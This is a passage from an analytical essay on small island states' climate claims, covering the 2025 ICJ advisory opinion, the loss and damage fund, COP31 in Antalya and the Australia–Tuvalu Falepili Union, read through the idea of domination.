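The most ambitious objection was that the climate treaties displace all other rules on the subject because they contain a carefully negotiated compromise. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes this argument to some high-emitting countries. If the Court had accepted it, the islands would have had to look for their rights in the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee can't settle disputes or order a remedy.

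### The duty to prevent harm

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), issued unanimously on 23 July, rejects the argument that the climate treaties displace all other rules. The judges found no contradiction between the treaties and other rules, and no sign that governments had meant the treaties to replace them. They also held that the treaties leave the general law of state responsibility in force, citing declarations that several states had made when joining them. So the declarations in which the islands had reserved their rights helped them more than thirty years later.

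The duty to prevent significant harm to the environment is part of customary law. It goes back to a 1941 arbitration between the United States and Canada over smelter fumes. The tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious damage in another. The International Court of Justice extended the duty to the climate. It accepted that no single activity causes the damage, but held that states must still prevent the harm their activities cause together, even if each would be insignificant alone.

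A state must act with due diligence, which means using all the means at its disposal to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm. The duty concerns effort rather than results, so a state doesn't breach it merely because the sea rises. But the court called the standard "stringent", since the science leaves no doubt about the danger. A government has to pass and enforce rules that achieve deep and rapid emissions cuts, assess the risks of what it plans, and notify and consult other states where appropriate.

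In the court's view, more capable states must do more, and the demands on a state increase as it develops. The court refused to divide states simply into developed and developing. It noted that some have developed considerably since 1992, now emit a great deal and have the means to act. China fits this description, though the court didn't name it.

A state acts unlawfully by failing to take proper care, not by emitting greenhouse gases as such. The court said that producing or subsidising fossil fuels, or licensing exploration for them, could amount to such a failure. Private companies' emissions do not excuse the state, because it has a duty to regulate those companies.

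The opinion also changes how to read the Paris Agreement. Each government still writes its own climate plan, as Stilz describes, but the court held that governments have limited discretion over the contents. Each plan must represent the highest ambition the country can manage, and all the plans together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. If a government submits an inadequate plan, a court with jurisdiction could order it to adopt a better one. Countries that leave the treaties still have duties under customary law, and Foster points out that these duties continue to bind the United States outside the Paris Agreement.

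States owe the duty of prevention to the whole international community, so any state may demand that another stop breaching it. An injured state may also claim restitution or compensation for itself, and it can pursue one emitter without pursuing the rest. To succeed, it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. The court found that such a link can be proved, but that judges should not presume it.

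This could be demanding in Yakel's case. Vanuatu would first have to prove that human-caused warming ruined the yams, which is a scientific question. It would then have to connect part of the loss to one state's breach. If that state produced a tenth of the relevant emissions, and proper regulation would have cut its emissions by a fifth, the breach would account for 2% of the total. If judges divided the loss in proportion, Vanuatu could recover 2% of it from that state, provided that a way of choosing chiefs could be given a monetary value. The court set no such formula and left the method to future cases.

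The court rejected the high emitters' first argument about human rights, holding that states must protect the climate to respect and ensure these rights. It rejected their second argument only in part, saying that how far a treaty protects people abroad depends on that treaty's wording.

### Paragraph 357

The court addresses self-determination in one short paragraph (357). It says that sea-level rise may force people to leave their homes, and may affect states' territorial integrity and their permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Because these principles are closely connected with self-determination, the court concludes, "sea level rise is not without consequences for the exercise of this right".

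The Melanesian group had asked the court to go much further and confirm that states whose emissions had caused significant harm had breached their duty to respect self-determination. In paragraph 357, the court says that the right is affected, but doesn't say that anyone has violated it or what anyone must do to protect it. The paragraph is part of a discussion of maritime boundaries and statehood. The operative part of the opinion, where the judges vote on their formal conclusions, doesn't mention self-determination.

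The paragraph also covers only the parts of the argument about resources and territory, not self-government, and it mentions only the sea. Rain and erratic seasons ruined Yakel's yams, so the village's complaint falls outside the paragraph on both counts.

Comar nevertheless calls the paragraph historic in his post for Völkerrechtsblog, because the court had never before applied self-determination outside decolonisation and occupation. He thinks its reasoning could extend to a country that extreme heat makes uninhabitable, and that claims for breach now seem possible. He is writing a doctorate on the subject and may be reading the paragraph optimistically. The judges could hardly have said less than "not without consequences" without ignoring the point. Still, the phrase makes it harder to argue that self-determination has nothing to do with climate damage, as some scholars had argued about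 lost territory.

The vote was unanimous, but the judges' individual opinions differed widely. According to Comar, Vice-President Julia Sebutinde of Uganda wanted the operative part to say that every state must take all necessary measures to protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable states. That wording would have turned an observation into a duty. Judge Bogdan Aurescu of Romania thought the right to self-determination could also have supported the court's conclusion that states need not redraw their maritime boundaries as their coasts retreat.

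Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia thought the court had already gone too far. He objected mainly to the court's statement, a few paragraphs later, that the disappearance of one of a state's constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". The islands had argued that a state should survive even if the sea took all its land. Tomka called the court's statement a "Delphic pronouncement", according to Columbia Law School. He thought that statehood and self-determination were both "heavily tied to territory", and that too few governments had taken a firm public position for a new customary rule to exist.

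Sebutinde's approach is better suited to the complaint about power. On Tomka's view, a people who lost all their land to the sea would probably also lose their state, and with it their standing to bring a claim about the loss. But his point about evidence is serious, since the court can't create a customary rule just because the islands need one.

### When the duty began

The International Court of Justice said little about past emissions in its opinion. In explaining why richer countries must do more, it acknowledged "the historical responsibility of certain States", but it didn't name those states or decide when the duty to prevent climate harm began. It said that these matters had to be assessed case by case, and that nobody had asked it to judge a particular state.

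The Melanesian group had argued for a very early starting date. It said that states have owed one another due diligence since the nineteenth century at the latest, and that the standard had become stringent by the 1960s, when the link between emissions and warming was well established. The date matters because more than half of all emissions since industrialisation came before 1990, according to IPCC figures that the court cites. A late starting date would therefore exclude most historical emissions from legal responsibility.

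The court also held that the polluter-pays principle is not part of the applicable law. It appears in none of the climate treaties, and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. The African leaders who asked industrialised countries in 2007 to "pay as you pollute" were therefore appealing to fairness, not to an existing legal rule. None of this weakens the charge of domination much, because that charge depends on what emitters can do now.

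### A breach without a master

Even if the court had found a breach of self-determination, that would not have amounted to a finding of domination. Suppose Arland, the invented country that an island can bring before an independent tribunal, carelessly exceeds its emissions cap and the sea submerges a village. The villagers have lost their territory and perhaps their way of governing themselves, so on the Melanesian group's argument Arland has breached their right to self-determination. That is a serious wrong, but Arland does not dominate them, because it has to answer to them before a tribunal that can order it to cut its emissions and pay for the damage.

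Now suppose that no tribunal has power over Borland, but its government is kind and cuts emissions enough for the village to keep its land, crops and ceremonies. The group's argument starts from losses, and the villagers have suffered none, so nobody has breached their right, at least as the group presented it. Yet Borland still dominates them, because they depend on what its next government decides.

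A broader reading of the right to self-determination would include freedom from domination. Under the covenants, peoples *freely* determine their political status and *freely* pursue their development. If, as Young thinks, a people is free only when no outsider holds unchecked power over it, then Borland's power denies self-determination even before anyone loses a garden. The court didn't adopt this reading, and nothing in paragraph 357 requires it.

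The group came closest to making the claim in its argument about aid. Noka was afraid of what lenders might demand, and a republican would take that fear seriously whether or not the lenders ever demanded anything. But the argument applies to lenders, not to emitters in general. Some lenders may also be high emitters, and they would then gain influence over Vanuatu from damage they helped to cause.

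The duty to prevent harm has more to do with domination than paragraph 357 does, although it does not mention freedom. It requires a state to have laws and enforcement in place, so Borland would not meet it just because its present ministers cared about the islands. Any state may complain of a breach, so Vanuatu would not have to wait until the village was under water. At least on paper, such a rule limits what a government may do at its own discretion, but the islanders would still need some way to make Borland obey it.

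Nobody in Washington or Beijing decides who becomes chief of Yakel, and probably nobody there has ever tried to. Under colonial rule, by contrast, officials could appoint a chief or ignore one. Pettit would still count the loss as interference if emissions caused it, because the villagers can no longer choose their leader in the way they want to. But a dead crop isn't enough to show domination, which depends on whether the governments that can make Tanna's weather worse have to answer to anyone there.

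## What did the accusation win, and what did it cost?

Since Gayoom's speech in 1987, vulnerable states have gained a temperature goal, a fund and a favourable court opinion, but their accusations may not have won these things. Over the same years the science improved, disasters grew more expensive, and rich countries found their own reasons to want an agreement, so politer speeches might have achieved as much. Accusations can also be wrongly blamed for a defeat, because governments often turn to them when bargaining is already failing.

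Better evidence would show that the accusation changed what someone did. For example, a witness might have seen a negotiator concede when an island leader made it, or an accused government might have worked to get a phrase removed, which it would be unlikely to do if the phrase were harmless. It also helps to compare what the accusation achieves in bodies where one government can block a decision with what it achieves in bodies that decide by majority vote.

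A charge of domination succeeds only if vulnerable states gain something they can use against an emitter that changes its mind. Their governments seldom use the word "domination", so the best available test is what happened to their complaint that the emitters decide everything and answer to nobody.

### One number at Copenhagen

AOSIS sought a 1.5°C limit at Copenhagen in 2009, and some of its members spoke of survival and betrayal. The Copenhagen Accord set a limit of 2°C and let each country choose its own emissions target. It mentioned 1.5°C only in its last paragraph, which called for a review by 2015 to consider a stricter goal. Developed countries also promised nearly $30 billion over three years and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020.

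Mark Lynas, a British writer who was advising the Maldives, was in the room at Copenhagen when the leaders negotiated. He wrote in the Guardian that China had tried to strike out 1.5°C, and that President Mohamed Nasheed had demanded to know how anyone could ask his country to go extinct. The figure stayed in the text, though Lynas thought the words around it made it almost meaningless. His account is the most direct evidence from Copenhagen that an accusation changed anyone's position. But Lynas was on Nasheed's side, and he also reported that Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, had supported Nasheed, so China may have given way to Brown rather than to the accusation.

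De Águeda Corneloup and Mol (2014), in *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations*, studied the islands' diplomacy at Copenhagen and stressed their moral leadership, since they had few other sources of power. That fits Lynas's story, but it fits less well with what happened in the full conference, which only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Protests by Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan all contributed to this. Where decisions need consensus, a simple objection has the same effect as accusing the leaders of betraying one's people.

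### The 1.5°C goal and the liability clause

Six years later, in the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Their best-known negotiator in Paris, Tony de Brum of the Marshall Islands, put more effort into recruiting the large emitters than into accusing them. He led the High Ambition Coalition, an informal group of island, African and Latin American countries that also included the European Union and the United States.

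The main rival explanation is scientific. Between 2013 and 2015, a UN review brought experts and negotiators together and concluded that governments should treat 2°C as a line to defend rather than a safe level of warming. But the review grew out of the paragraph that Nasheed fought over, so the science persuaded people partly because the islands had helped make sure the question was asked.

The explanation that the goal required little of large emitters is harder to dismiss. The agreement does not require any government to achieve a particular cut, so a large emitter could accept 1.5°C without giving up control over a single power station. In return, the emitters got a limit on Article 8, the separate article on loss and damage (climate harm that neither emissions cuts nor adaptation prevents) that the islands and the LDCs wanted. Paragraph 51 of the decision that governments adopted alongside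 the treaty states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

The United States had insisted on this. Its secretary of state, John Kerry, said at the time that Congress would never accept an agreement that created a legal remedy for loss and damage. This is good evidence that the demand for compensation worried the American government, but weaker evidence that the accusation behind it did, since a government that feared lawsuits would want the clause even if the islands had demanded compensation without accusing anyone.

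The islands gave up less than they seemed to. The clause covers only Article 8, and several island states had reserved their rights under other rules of international law. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that those rules still apply. It also strengthened the goal the islands had won in 2015, which no government then had to act on, by making it a standard for judging each government's plan. By the time of the ruling, however, the world had emitted so much that it was likely to miss the goal.

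### A fund without liability

In 1991 AOSIS proposed an insurance pool to compensate islands for sea-level rise, funded by developed countries according to their wealth and emissions. Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund 31 years later, at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt. *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026) reports that they formally established it on the first day of the next conference and that several made pledges immediately.

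The long delay suggests that accusation wasn't enough. In the summer of 2022, floods killed more than 1,700 people in Pakistan, which chaired the G77, and the group stayed united behind the demand. The European Union then dropped its opposition in the last days of the conference, on condition that the money went to the most vulnerable countries and that more countries paid in. A large country's disaster and a united bloc probably explain the timing better than anything the islands said, though the islands had kept the demand alive for three decades.

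The fund's founding decision repeats the bargain from Paris by describing the arrangements as based on cooperation and involving no liability or compensation. In July 2023 Kerry, by then the American climate envoy, told Congress that the United States would under no circumstances pay climate reparations. Less than five months later the United States pledged $17.5 million to the fund, evidently willing to give money as long as nobody called it a debt.

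And it didn't give much. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, sets out the fund's position in July 2026, using figures from the World Bank, which looks after the money:

| | Million US dollars |
|---|---|
| Available | 474 |
| Signed contributions not yet received | 128 |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | 197 |
| Requests from developing countries | 2,800 |

Donors had yet to deliver about two fifths of the roughly $800 million they had pledged to the loss and damage fund, and even the full amount would cover less than 30% of the money requested. The fund's board had set aside only $342 million, about an eighth of the amount requested. The fund had 176 requests, and those from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti were the first to reach the board for a decision, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia. *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists,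 But The Money Doesn't* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that countries hit by disasters were still waiting for support at the end of November.

Floods on the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal and China in August 2026 were an early test for the fund. Its board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to try out requests made outside the normal period. Nepal asked for $20 million, which Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) puts at 0.7% of the floods' cost. The fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders that the fund must go "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026).

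The small and least developed states won some protection inside the fund. According to UNFCCC material, they are entitled to at least half of the money in its start-up phase, in grants of $5 million to $20 million. Devex reports that at an April 2025 meeting in Barbados, the board was so divided over which countries would be eligible that one member threatened to lock the others in the room until they decided. But contributions remain voluntary, and the islands can't make a donor keep paying. The fund therefore addresses a small part of the complaint about harm and almost none of the complaint about power.

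### After the court's opinion

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion came closer to giving the islands something they could use. Vanuatu then asked the UN General Assembly to endorse the opinion and set up an international register of damage, where states could record evidence and claims. The register would have kept the evidence ready for use in court, though it would not have paid compensation.

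The US State Department told every American embassy and consulate that it "strongly objects" to the resolution, which "could pose a major threat to US industry". It urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026). Vanuatu refused, but after nearly a dozen rounds of consultation it gave up the register to win more votes.

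The resolution passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Of these, Liberia and Yemen are least developed countries. Neither China nor India voted against the resolution. The assembly also rejected amendments from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait that would have weakened references to the opinion as a guide for climate policy, according to BSS, Bangladesh's state news agency.

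PINA (2026) reports that Belize's ambassador, speaking for AOSIS, called the vote a defining moment for international law. The assembly agreed only to modest steps. The secretary-general will report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, and governments will discuss the subject again in 2028. According to ICLRC, a legal research centre in Moscow, this work must go ahead "without attributing responsibility". IISD records that Vanuatu itself assured other governments that the text assigned responsibility to no state. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) called the resolution flawed for this reason.

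Weakening the text therefore won the resolution part of its majority. But the resolution still repeats the court's statement that a state in breach may owe "full reparation", and the United States still opposed it. The American representative objected that the court's reasoning would interfere with each state's sovereign right to manage its own energy policy. This objection relies on the non-interference model that Young criticised. In making it, the United States almost conceded the islands' point, because it was claiming that outsiders may not judge its choices about coal and oil even when they live with the results.

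Courts have made some use of the new law, mostly in cases people bring against their own governments. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. It found no violation, but said that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before it approves production. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island it governs, from climate change. Greenpeace had brought that case before the opinion existed, so the opinion did not prompt it. Bonaire's people could also use a Dutch court because they live under Dutch rule, while villagers in Vanuatu, which is independent, have no such check on any high emitter.

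### Who wanted the Antalya Pact?

COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main political text. The draft, called the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would exceed it in the coming years. It recognised that the risk of loss and damage grows with every increment of warming, but it didn't mention the need to move away from fossil fuels, according to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026).

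AOSIS said the COP31 text did not guarantee its members' survival, according to EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026). But a government may call a text inadequate and still prefer it to nothing, and in this case the vulnerable states disagreed among themselves.

Two accounts of the Antalya pact's collapse differ on who was to blame. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected a pact that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In the Third World Network report *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

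Although the two accounts differ in tone, in both the Europeans refused the final text and some vulnerable countries sided with them. Chatterjee and Kung describe a few members of AOSIS and the LDC group joining the EU, under the High Ambition Coalition banner, in telling the conference's presidency that they would reject any outcome without a fossil fuel roadmap. Fiji and Panama joined the EU, the UK and Switzerland in the last huddle over the text.

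But other negotiators from AOSIS and the LDCs joined the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, in asking the presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus. Some objected that the roadmap was only a voluntary Brazilian initiative, and one accused the Europeans of hypocrisy for buying African gas. So AOSIS and the LDCs were each divided on the question that made the pact fail.

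Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources, and their organisation campaigns for developing countries' interests, so their description of European threats needs some caution. Their arithmetic does too. They report that the EU said 130 countries supported the roadmap, and reply that the groups against it add up to more than 100 developing countries. Both figures can't be right, because the climate convention has only 198 parties. Chatterjee and Kung's count includes an unstated number of AOSIS and LDC members, and the groups they add together overlap. Carbon Brief better explains what the pact lacked, but Chatterjee and Kung help to explain why poor countries might have wanted it anyway.

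The EU could probably have blocked the pact without the islands' accusations, but Fiji and the others gave it some moral cover against the charge that rich countries were imposing their priorities on the poor. The islands that joined the EU gained a powerful ally for a demand they had made for years. They still didn't get the roadmap, and they lost the reaffirmation of 1.5°C that the pact contained.

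### Where moral authority works

Betzold (2010), in *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations*, argued that AOSIS members made up for their weakness in the 1990s by borrowing power from outside. An island government has few experts and cannot make economic threats, but it can draw on sympathetic scientists, campaigners and larger states. Antalya suggests that the lenders also use the arrangement for their own purposes.

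Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and the chair of AOSIS, said during COP31 that small island states have "little leverage" alone but can "speak pretty loudly" together. The New Indian Express' *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes these states as often acting as a conscience to larger countries.

In May 2026 Vanuatu won in the General Assembly without the votes of the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Six months later in Antalya, at a conference that decides by consensus, the islands needed every large emitter's agreement and got almost nothing on fossil fuels. The comparison is rough, because the two texts differed and only one would have set the course of the climate talks, but it suggests that voting rules matter more than rhetoric. The negotiators in Antalya also couldn't agree on an agenda item about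 how the talks make decisions, so they postponed it to the next conference.

Moral authority seems to get subjects onto the agenda and make it embarrassing to remove them. That would explain why the 1.5°C limit survived at Copenhagen and why the demand for a loss and damage fund lasted 31 years. But moral authority doesn't give a small state leverage over what a large emitter does next.

### Did the emitters harden?

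Critics of confrontation argue that rich countries would have been less afraid of paying if the islands had asked for help instead of compensation. They can point to a long run of defensive drafting by emitters, who excluded liability in Paris and again when they set up the fund, and who helped remove the register in New York.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The liability clause had dropped out of the climate convention by 1992, before most of the accusations. The United States has resisted legal responsibility in much the same way ever since, so its resistance looks like a fixed position rather than a reaction to the accusations.

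Donors also resist very mild language. In Antalya the LDCs asked governments to call on developed countries for substantial and predictable grants to the fund. A later draft only recognised the importance of "adequate and predictable resources", and the final text dropped that too, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), another Third World Network report. At the fund's board meeting in July, Palmuu reports, developed countries had objected when a draft changed "encouraging" new contributions to "urging" them, and had turned down a pledging event. None of this wording accused them of terrorism or colonialism; they were avoiding an obligation to pay.

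Some large emitters have even softened their positions. Germany and France argued before the court for a narrow reading of human rights duties, by the Melanesian Spearhead Group's account, yet both are among the sponsors of the draft resolution that the UN General Assembly (2026) circulated before the May vote. The Netherlands belonged to the core group that wrote it, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). These governments may have found the resolution easier to sponsor once the register was gone, but their involvement still suggests that the accusation did not harden every government that heard it.

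### Islanders as victims

The accusation may also harm the islanders. To shame a high emitter, a leader has to describe people who will lose everything, and listeners may remember their helplessness and forget who caused it. The geographer Carol Farbotko argued in *Wishful Sinking* (2010) that outsiders had turned Tuvalu into a sort of laboratory for proving that climate change is real, a purpose the islands served best by disappearing. In *The First Climate Refugees?* (2012), Farbotko and Heather Lazrus found that Tuvaluans often rejected the label "climate refugees".

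Blomfield uses Jon Barnett and John Campbell's work on colonial policy. Barnett also warned, with Neil Adger in *Climate Dangers and Atoll Countries* (2003), that the expectation of disaster could harm atoll countries before rising seas did. If everyone believes an atoll is doomed, donors have less reason to build a hospital there, and its people have less reason to look after their fishing grounds.

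Calling the islands "sinking" raises a problem of accuracy as well as dignity. Kench, Ford and Owen (2018), in *Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways for atoll nations*, compared old and recent images of Tuvalu's 101 islands and found that total land area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014, because waves had piled up sediment on many of the shores. The finding doesn't refute islanders' fears, since land can grow and still become uninhabitable if salt water gets into the wells and gardens. But it does show that "sinking" poorly describes what has happened so far, and a government that relies on the word gives its opponents an easy reply.

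However, more than a third of Tuvalu's people have applied for a climate migration visa to Australia, according to Arab News. They may want work, schooling or a second option, but the number of applicants still casts some doubt on the claim that outsiders have exaggerated the danger. Farbotko also mainly criticizes foreign journalists and campaigners. Pacific activists have themselves challenged the image of drowning islanders with the slogan "We are not drowning, we are fighting".

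Under the treaty behind those visas, Australia, a major coal exporter, admits up to 280 Tuvaluans a year and promises help after disasters. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with any other state. Concern about Chinese influence in the Pacific probably explains this condition better than the victim image does, but a country in less danger would have had less need to accept it.

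A charge of domination ought to suffer less from the problem than a plea for survival. Someone who pleads to be saved asks for protection, from a protector who may be kind or unkind, whereas someone who says "you must answer to us" asks, as an equal, for a power of their own. Napat's demand for accountability has this form. Even so, a minister who makes the charge has to begin by saying that his country has no effective means of defence, and a headline writer may report only that.

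### Splits and paymasters

In 2022 the G77 united behind a loss and damage fund that rich countries would be asked to pay into, but in Copenhagen and Antalya it divided over limits on emissions and fossil fuels, which would also constrain China, India and Saudi Arabia. This suggests that developing countries unite behind an accusation against rich countries but divide over one against high emitters, however mild the wording.

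Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012) asked in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations: from unity to fragmentation?* whether the alliance could stay together as the talks covered more subjects. Its members all fear the rising sea, but their economies differ. Singapore is rich, Trinidad and Tobago exports gas, and Haiti is among the poorest countries in the world. These different interests would divide the islands anyway, so the division in Antalya is not good evidence that accusing the emitters splits them.

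Many of the accusers also depend on money from the states they accuse. In April 2010 the United States confirmed that it was withholding climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had opposed the Copenhagen Accord. According to American diplomatic cables that the Guardian published later that year, the EU's climate commissioner told US officials that AOSIS countries could be their best allies because the islands needed finance. According to another cable, the Maldives' ambassador-designate to the United States discussed what help his country might get if it supported the accord.

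The Maldives had already defended the accord in Copenhagen, when Nasheed believed that a poor deal was better than none. So although the money looks like payment for consent, it may have rewarded a choice he had made for other reasons. Dependence on aid also doesn't always silence a government. Vanuatu relies heavily on foreign aid, but it took the emitters to court, ignored American pressure to withdraw its resolution, and put it to a vote.

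## What would end the domination?

Vanuatu could defy its donors, but it couldn't make any of them burn less coal. If the donors cut their emissions anyway, the islanders would be safer, but in Smith's view they would still be dominated under a climate regime that rests on the emitters' goodwill.

On Pettit's definition, though, an emitter has less power over others when its cuts are hard to reverse. Suppose that Borland, the invented emitter that no tribunal can reach, halves its emissions. If it does so by running its coal plants at half capacity, the next government can turn them up again. If it demolishes the plants and builds wind farms, a government that wanted the old emissions back would have to pay for new plants and wait years for them, so Borland would have less power over the village. Smith partly allows for this, since he expects low-carbon economies to develop their own material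 reasons to stay low-carbon. Even so, Borland alone chose whether to cut and how fast, and the villagers had to live with the result.

Smith thinks domination can end in two ways: the weaker party gets some means of contesting what the stronger one does, or the two become more equal in power. A remedy should do one or the other, and it shouldn't put vulnerable states at the mercy of whoever supplies it.

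### Who pays for the wall

Adaptation finance is money from richer countries that helps poorer ones protect themselves from climate change, for example with sea walls or irrigation. In *Three Injustices of Adaptation Finance*, Schulan and Heilinger (2024) assess it as relational egalitarians, who think justice is mainly about whether people and institutions treat one another as equals. They therefore ask who decides and who depends on others' decisions, which are also republican questions.

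Schulan and Heilinger think the fundamental injustice is that countries which did little to cause the warming need to adapt at all. They also object that rich countries have not paid what they promised. The $100 billion a year that these countries pledged in Copenhagen was for both adaptation and emissions cuts, and it was meant to be "new and additional". Estimates of how much has arrived differ over how to count loans and whether relabelled development aid is new. For 2014, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated total climate finance at $37.9 billion, while India's finance ministry put it at $1 billion to $2.2 billion. Whatever the true figure, Schulan and Heilinger say, the donors were free to make the promise and to break it without fear of being held to account.

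Schulan and Heilinger's remaining objection is to donors choosing the criteria for sharing out the money. Even a seemingly fair criterion like vulnerability rewards a government for presenting its country as helpless, and draws attention to the recipient's weakness and away from whoever caused it. They think that even adequate payments can entrench a hierarchy between a needy recipient and a generous donor.

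Generous finance can also create a new dependence. Suppose a donor builds an island a sea wall that costs $3 million a year to maintain. If the donor pays for the upkeep annually, it can threaten to stop, and the families who have settled behind the wall are exposed to the donor's decisions as well as to the sea. If the donor instead gives the island $75 million at the start and the island earns 4% a year on it, the interest covers the upkeep and the donor has no further say.

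The wall would also improve the island's bargaining position. In the invented figures used earlier, the island would give up almost 20% of its national income to get a weak deal. If the wall reduced its losses to 30% without a deal and 22% under a weak one, the island would give up no more than 8%. But the emitters could still raise the sea above the wall, and money would not give the island any say over that.

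Schulan and Heilinger want everyone affected to choose the criteria together as equals. Participants would have to represent their own populations properly and commit to not exploiting their power. That last condition is a weak point because only the powerful could enforce it, so the others would still depend on their goodwill, as they would under a kind master. *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice* (Stilz 2024) proposes a firmer measure, a mandatory global tax to pay for adaptation where people already live. If someone could collect the tax, governments could no longer decide each year whether to be generous.

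### The price of a way out

Australia's climate visas for Tuvaluans come from a treaty named *Falepili*, a Tuvaluan word for good neighbourliness, care and mutual respect. Gamboa and Goh (2025), in *Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union*, call it the first and only bilateral agreement on climate mobility. Applicants enter a random ballot, and Australia admits at most 280 people a year. PMN's *Tuvalu PM calls for Pacific unity amid Taiwan tensions* mentions reports of as many as 4,000 applications. Admitting that many people would take about 14 years.

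Tuvaluans who win a place under the treaty can live in Australia indefinitely, travel back and forth, and apply for Australian citizenship without losing their own. Because they can leave, they depend less on what emitters do to the atoll. Those who become Australian citizens also gain a vote in Australian elections, which they can use to oppose a government's coal policy.

What the treaty does for Tuvalu as a state is less clear. Under the *Treaty text Falepili Union*, published by Australia's foreign ministry, Australia must help Tuvalu, when asked, respond to a major natural disaster, an international health emergency or military aggression. The treaty also recognises that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite sea-level rise, which goes further than the International Court of Justice's cautious remark. In return, Australia gets a say over Tuvalu's security dealings with others, including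 those on policing, border protection, cyber security, ports, telecommunications and energy infrastructure.

*The Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union* (2023), a commentary on the Australian development policy blog Devpolicy, said Tuvalu would cede "seemingly wide-ranging" control. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, described the clause as a veto and reported that a former Tuvaluan leader had called the agreement "shameful". Australian security analysts don't really dispute that Australia gained a veto. *Friends to all*, published in a Canberra think tank's The Strategist, describes the treaty as the first of several to give Australia some control or veto over a partner's foreign engagements.

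The two governments describe the clause more mildly in DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum*, which their foreign ministers signed in May 2024. They say Tuvalu proposed the union, needs no permission to start talks with other partners, and can still accept help with health, education or climate adaptation from anyone. They expect only a narrow set of cases to cause concern, and they expect friendly consultation to settle most of them. PMN reports that Tuvalu's prime minister, Feleti Teo, also says the treaty has safeguards for his country's sovereignty.

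Green and Guilfoyle (2024), in *Australia Tuvalu Falepili Union Treaty*, reject the view that the clause downgrades Tuvalu's legal status as an independent state. They are probably right, but a state can be fully independent in law and still be under another's power. To judge whether Tuvalu is, we need to know what it can do if Australia refuses consent. It can't go to court, because the treaty sends disputes to a joint committee of the two governments and rules out outside tribunals. Fiji seems to have accepted similar terms. Naimatau (2026), in *Fiji cannot take Australia to court under new treaty, MPs hear*, reports that Fiji's remedy under its new treaty with Australia is to withdraw.

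Tuvalu, too, can suspend its obligations during a dispute or leave on twelve months' notice, and the memorandum presents these rights as the ultimate safeguard. Australia has the same rights, but if either country left, Australia would lose a say over a small neighbour's ports and cables, while Tuvalu would lose the visa route for its people and a promise of help after disasters, with little prospect of replacing them elsewhere.

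A worker has some leverage as long as his employer badly needs him. Tuvalu used similar leverage with Australia, which wanted to keep Chinese security forces out of the region. Green and Guilfoyle describe how Australia's development assistance to Tuvalu rose from 17.1 million Australian dollars in one financial year to 86.7 million in the next, while ratification was still in doubt. But this leverage depends on a rivalry between larger countries, and Tuvalu can't keep that rivalry going.

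Philosophers also disagree about what displaced people can demand. Matthew Lister thinks they have a claim to full membership in a decent state that offers them a range of good lives, but no claim to keep a particular way of life. Stilz replies that people build their work, friendships and religious practices around a place. She argues that their interest in keeping these outweighs rich societies' interest in inefficient cars and houses. If people must move, she wants them to be able to go as a community, through a fair procedure, to territory where they can govern themselves. The treaty might satisfy Lister for those who win the ballot, but it doesn't meet Stilz's conditions.

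It also does not restrain anyone's emissions. A year after it took effect, Tuvalu was still demanding legally binding obligations for polluters, according to *Tuvalu speaks up before rising sea levels drowns its voice* (Mathieson, 2025).

### An authority over the emitters

Binding obligations need someone to set and enforce them. Stilz argues that an international climate authority could legitimately do this, even against a government that objected, if it met four conditions:

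- The world needs it to define and enforce the cooperation that protects everyone's self-determination.
- Its laws are at least minimally just.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it.
- It leaves each people free to shape its own constitution, economy and public life.

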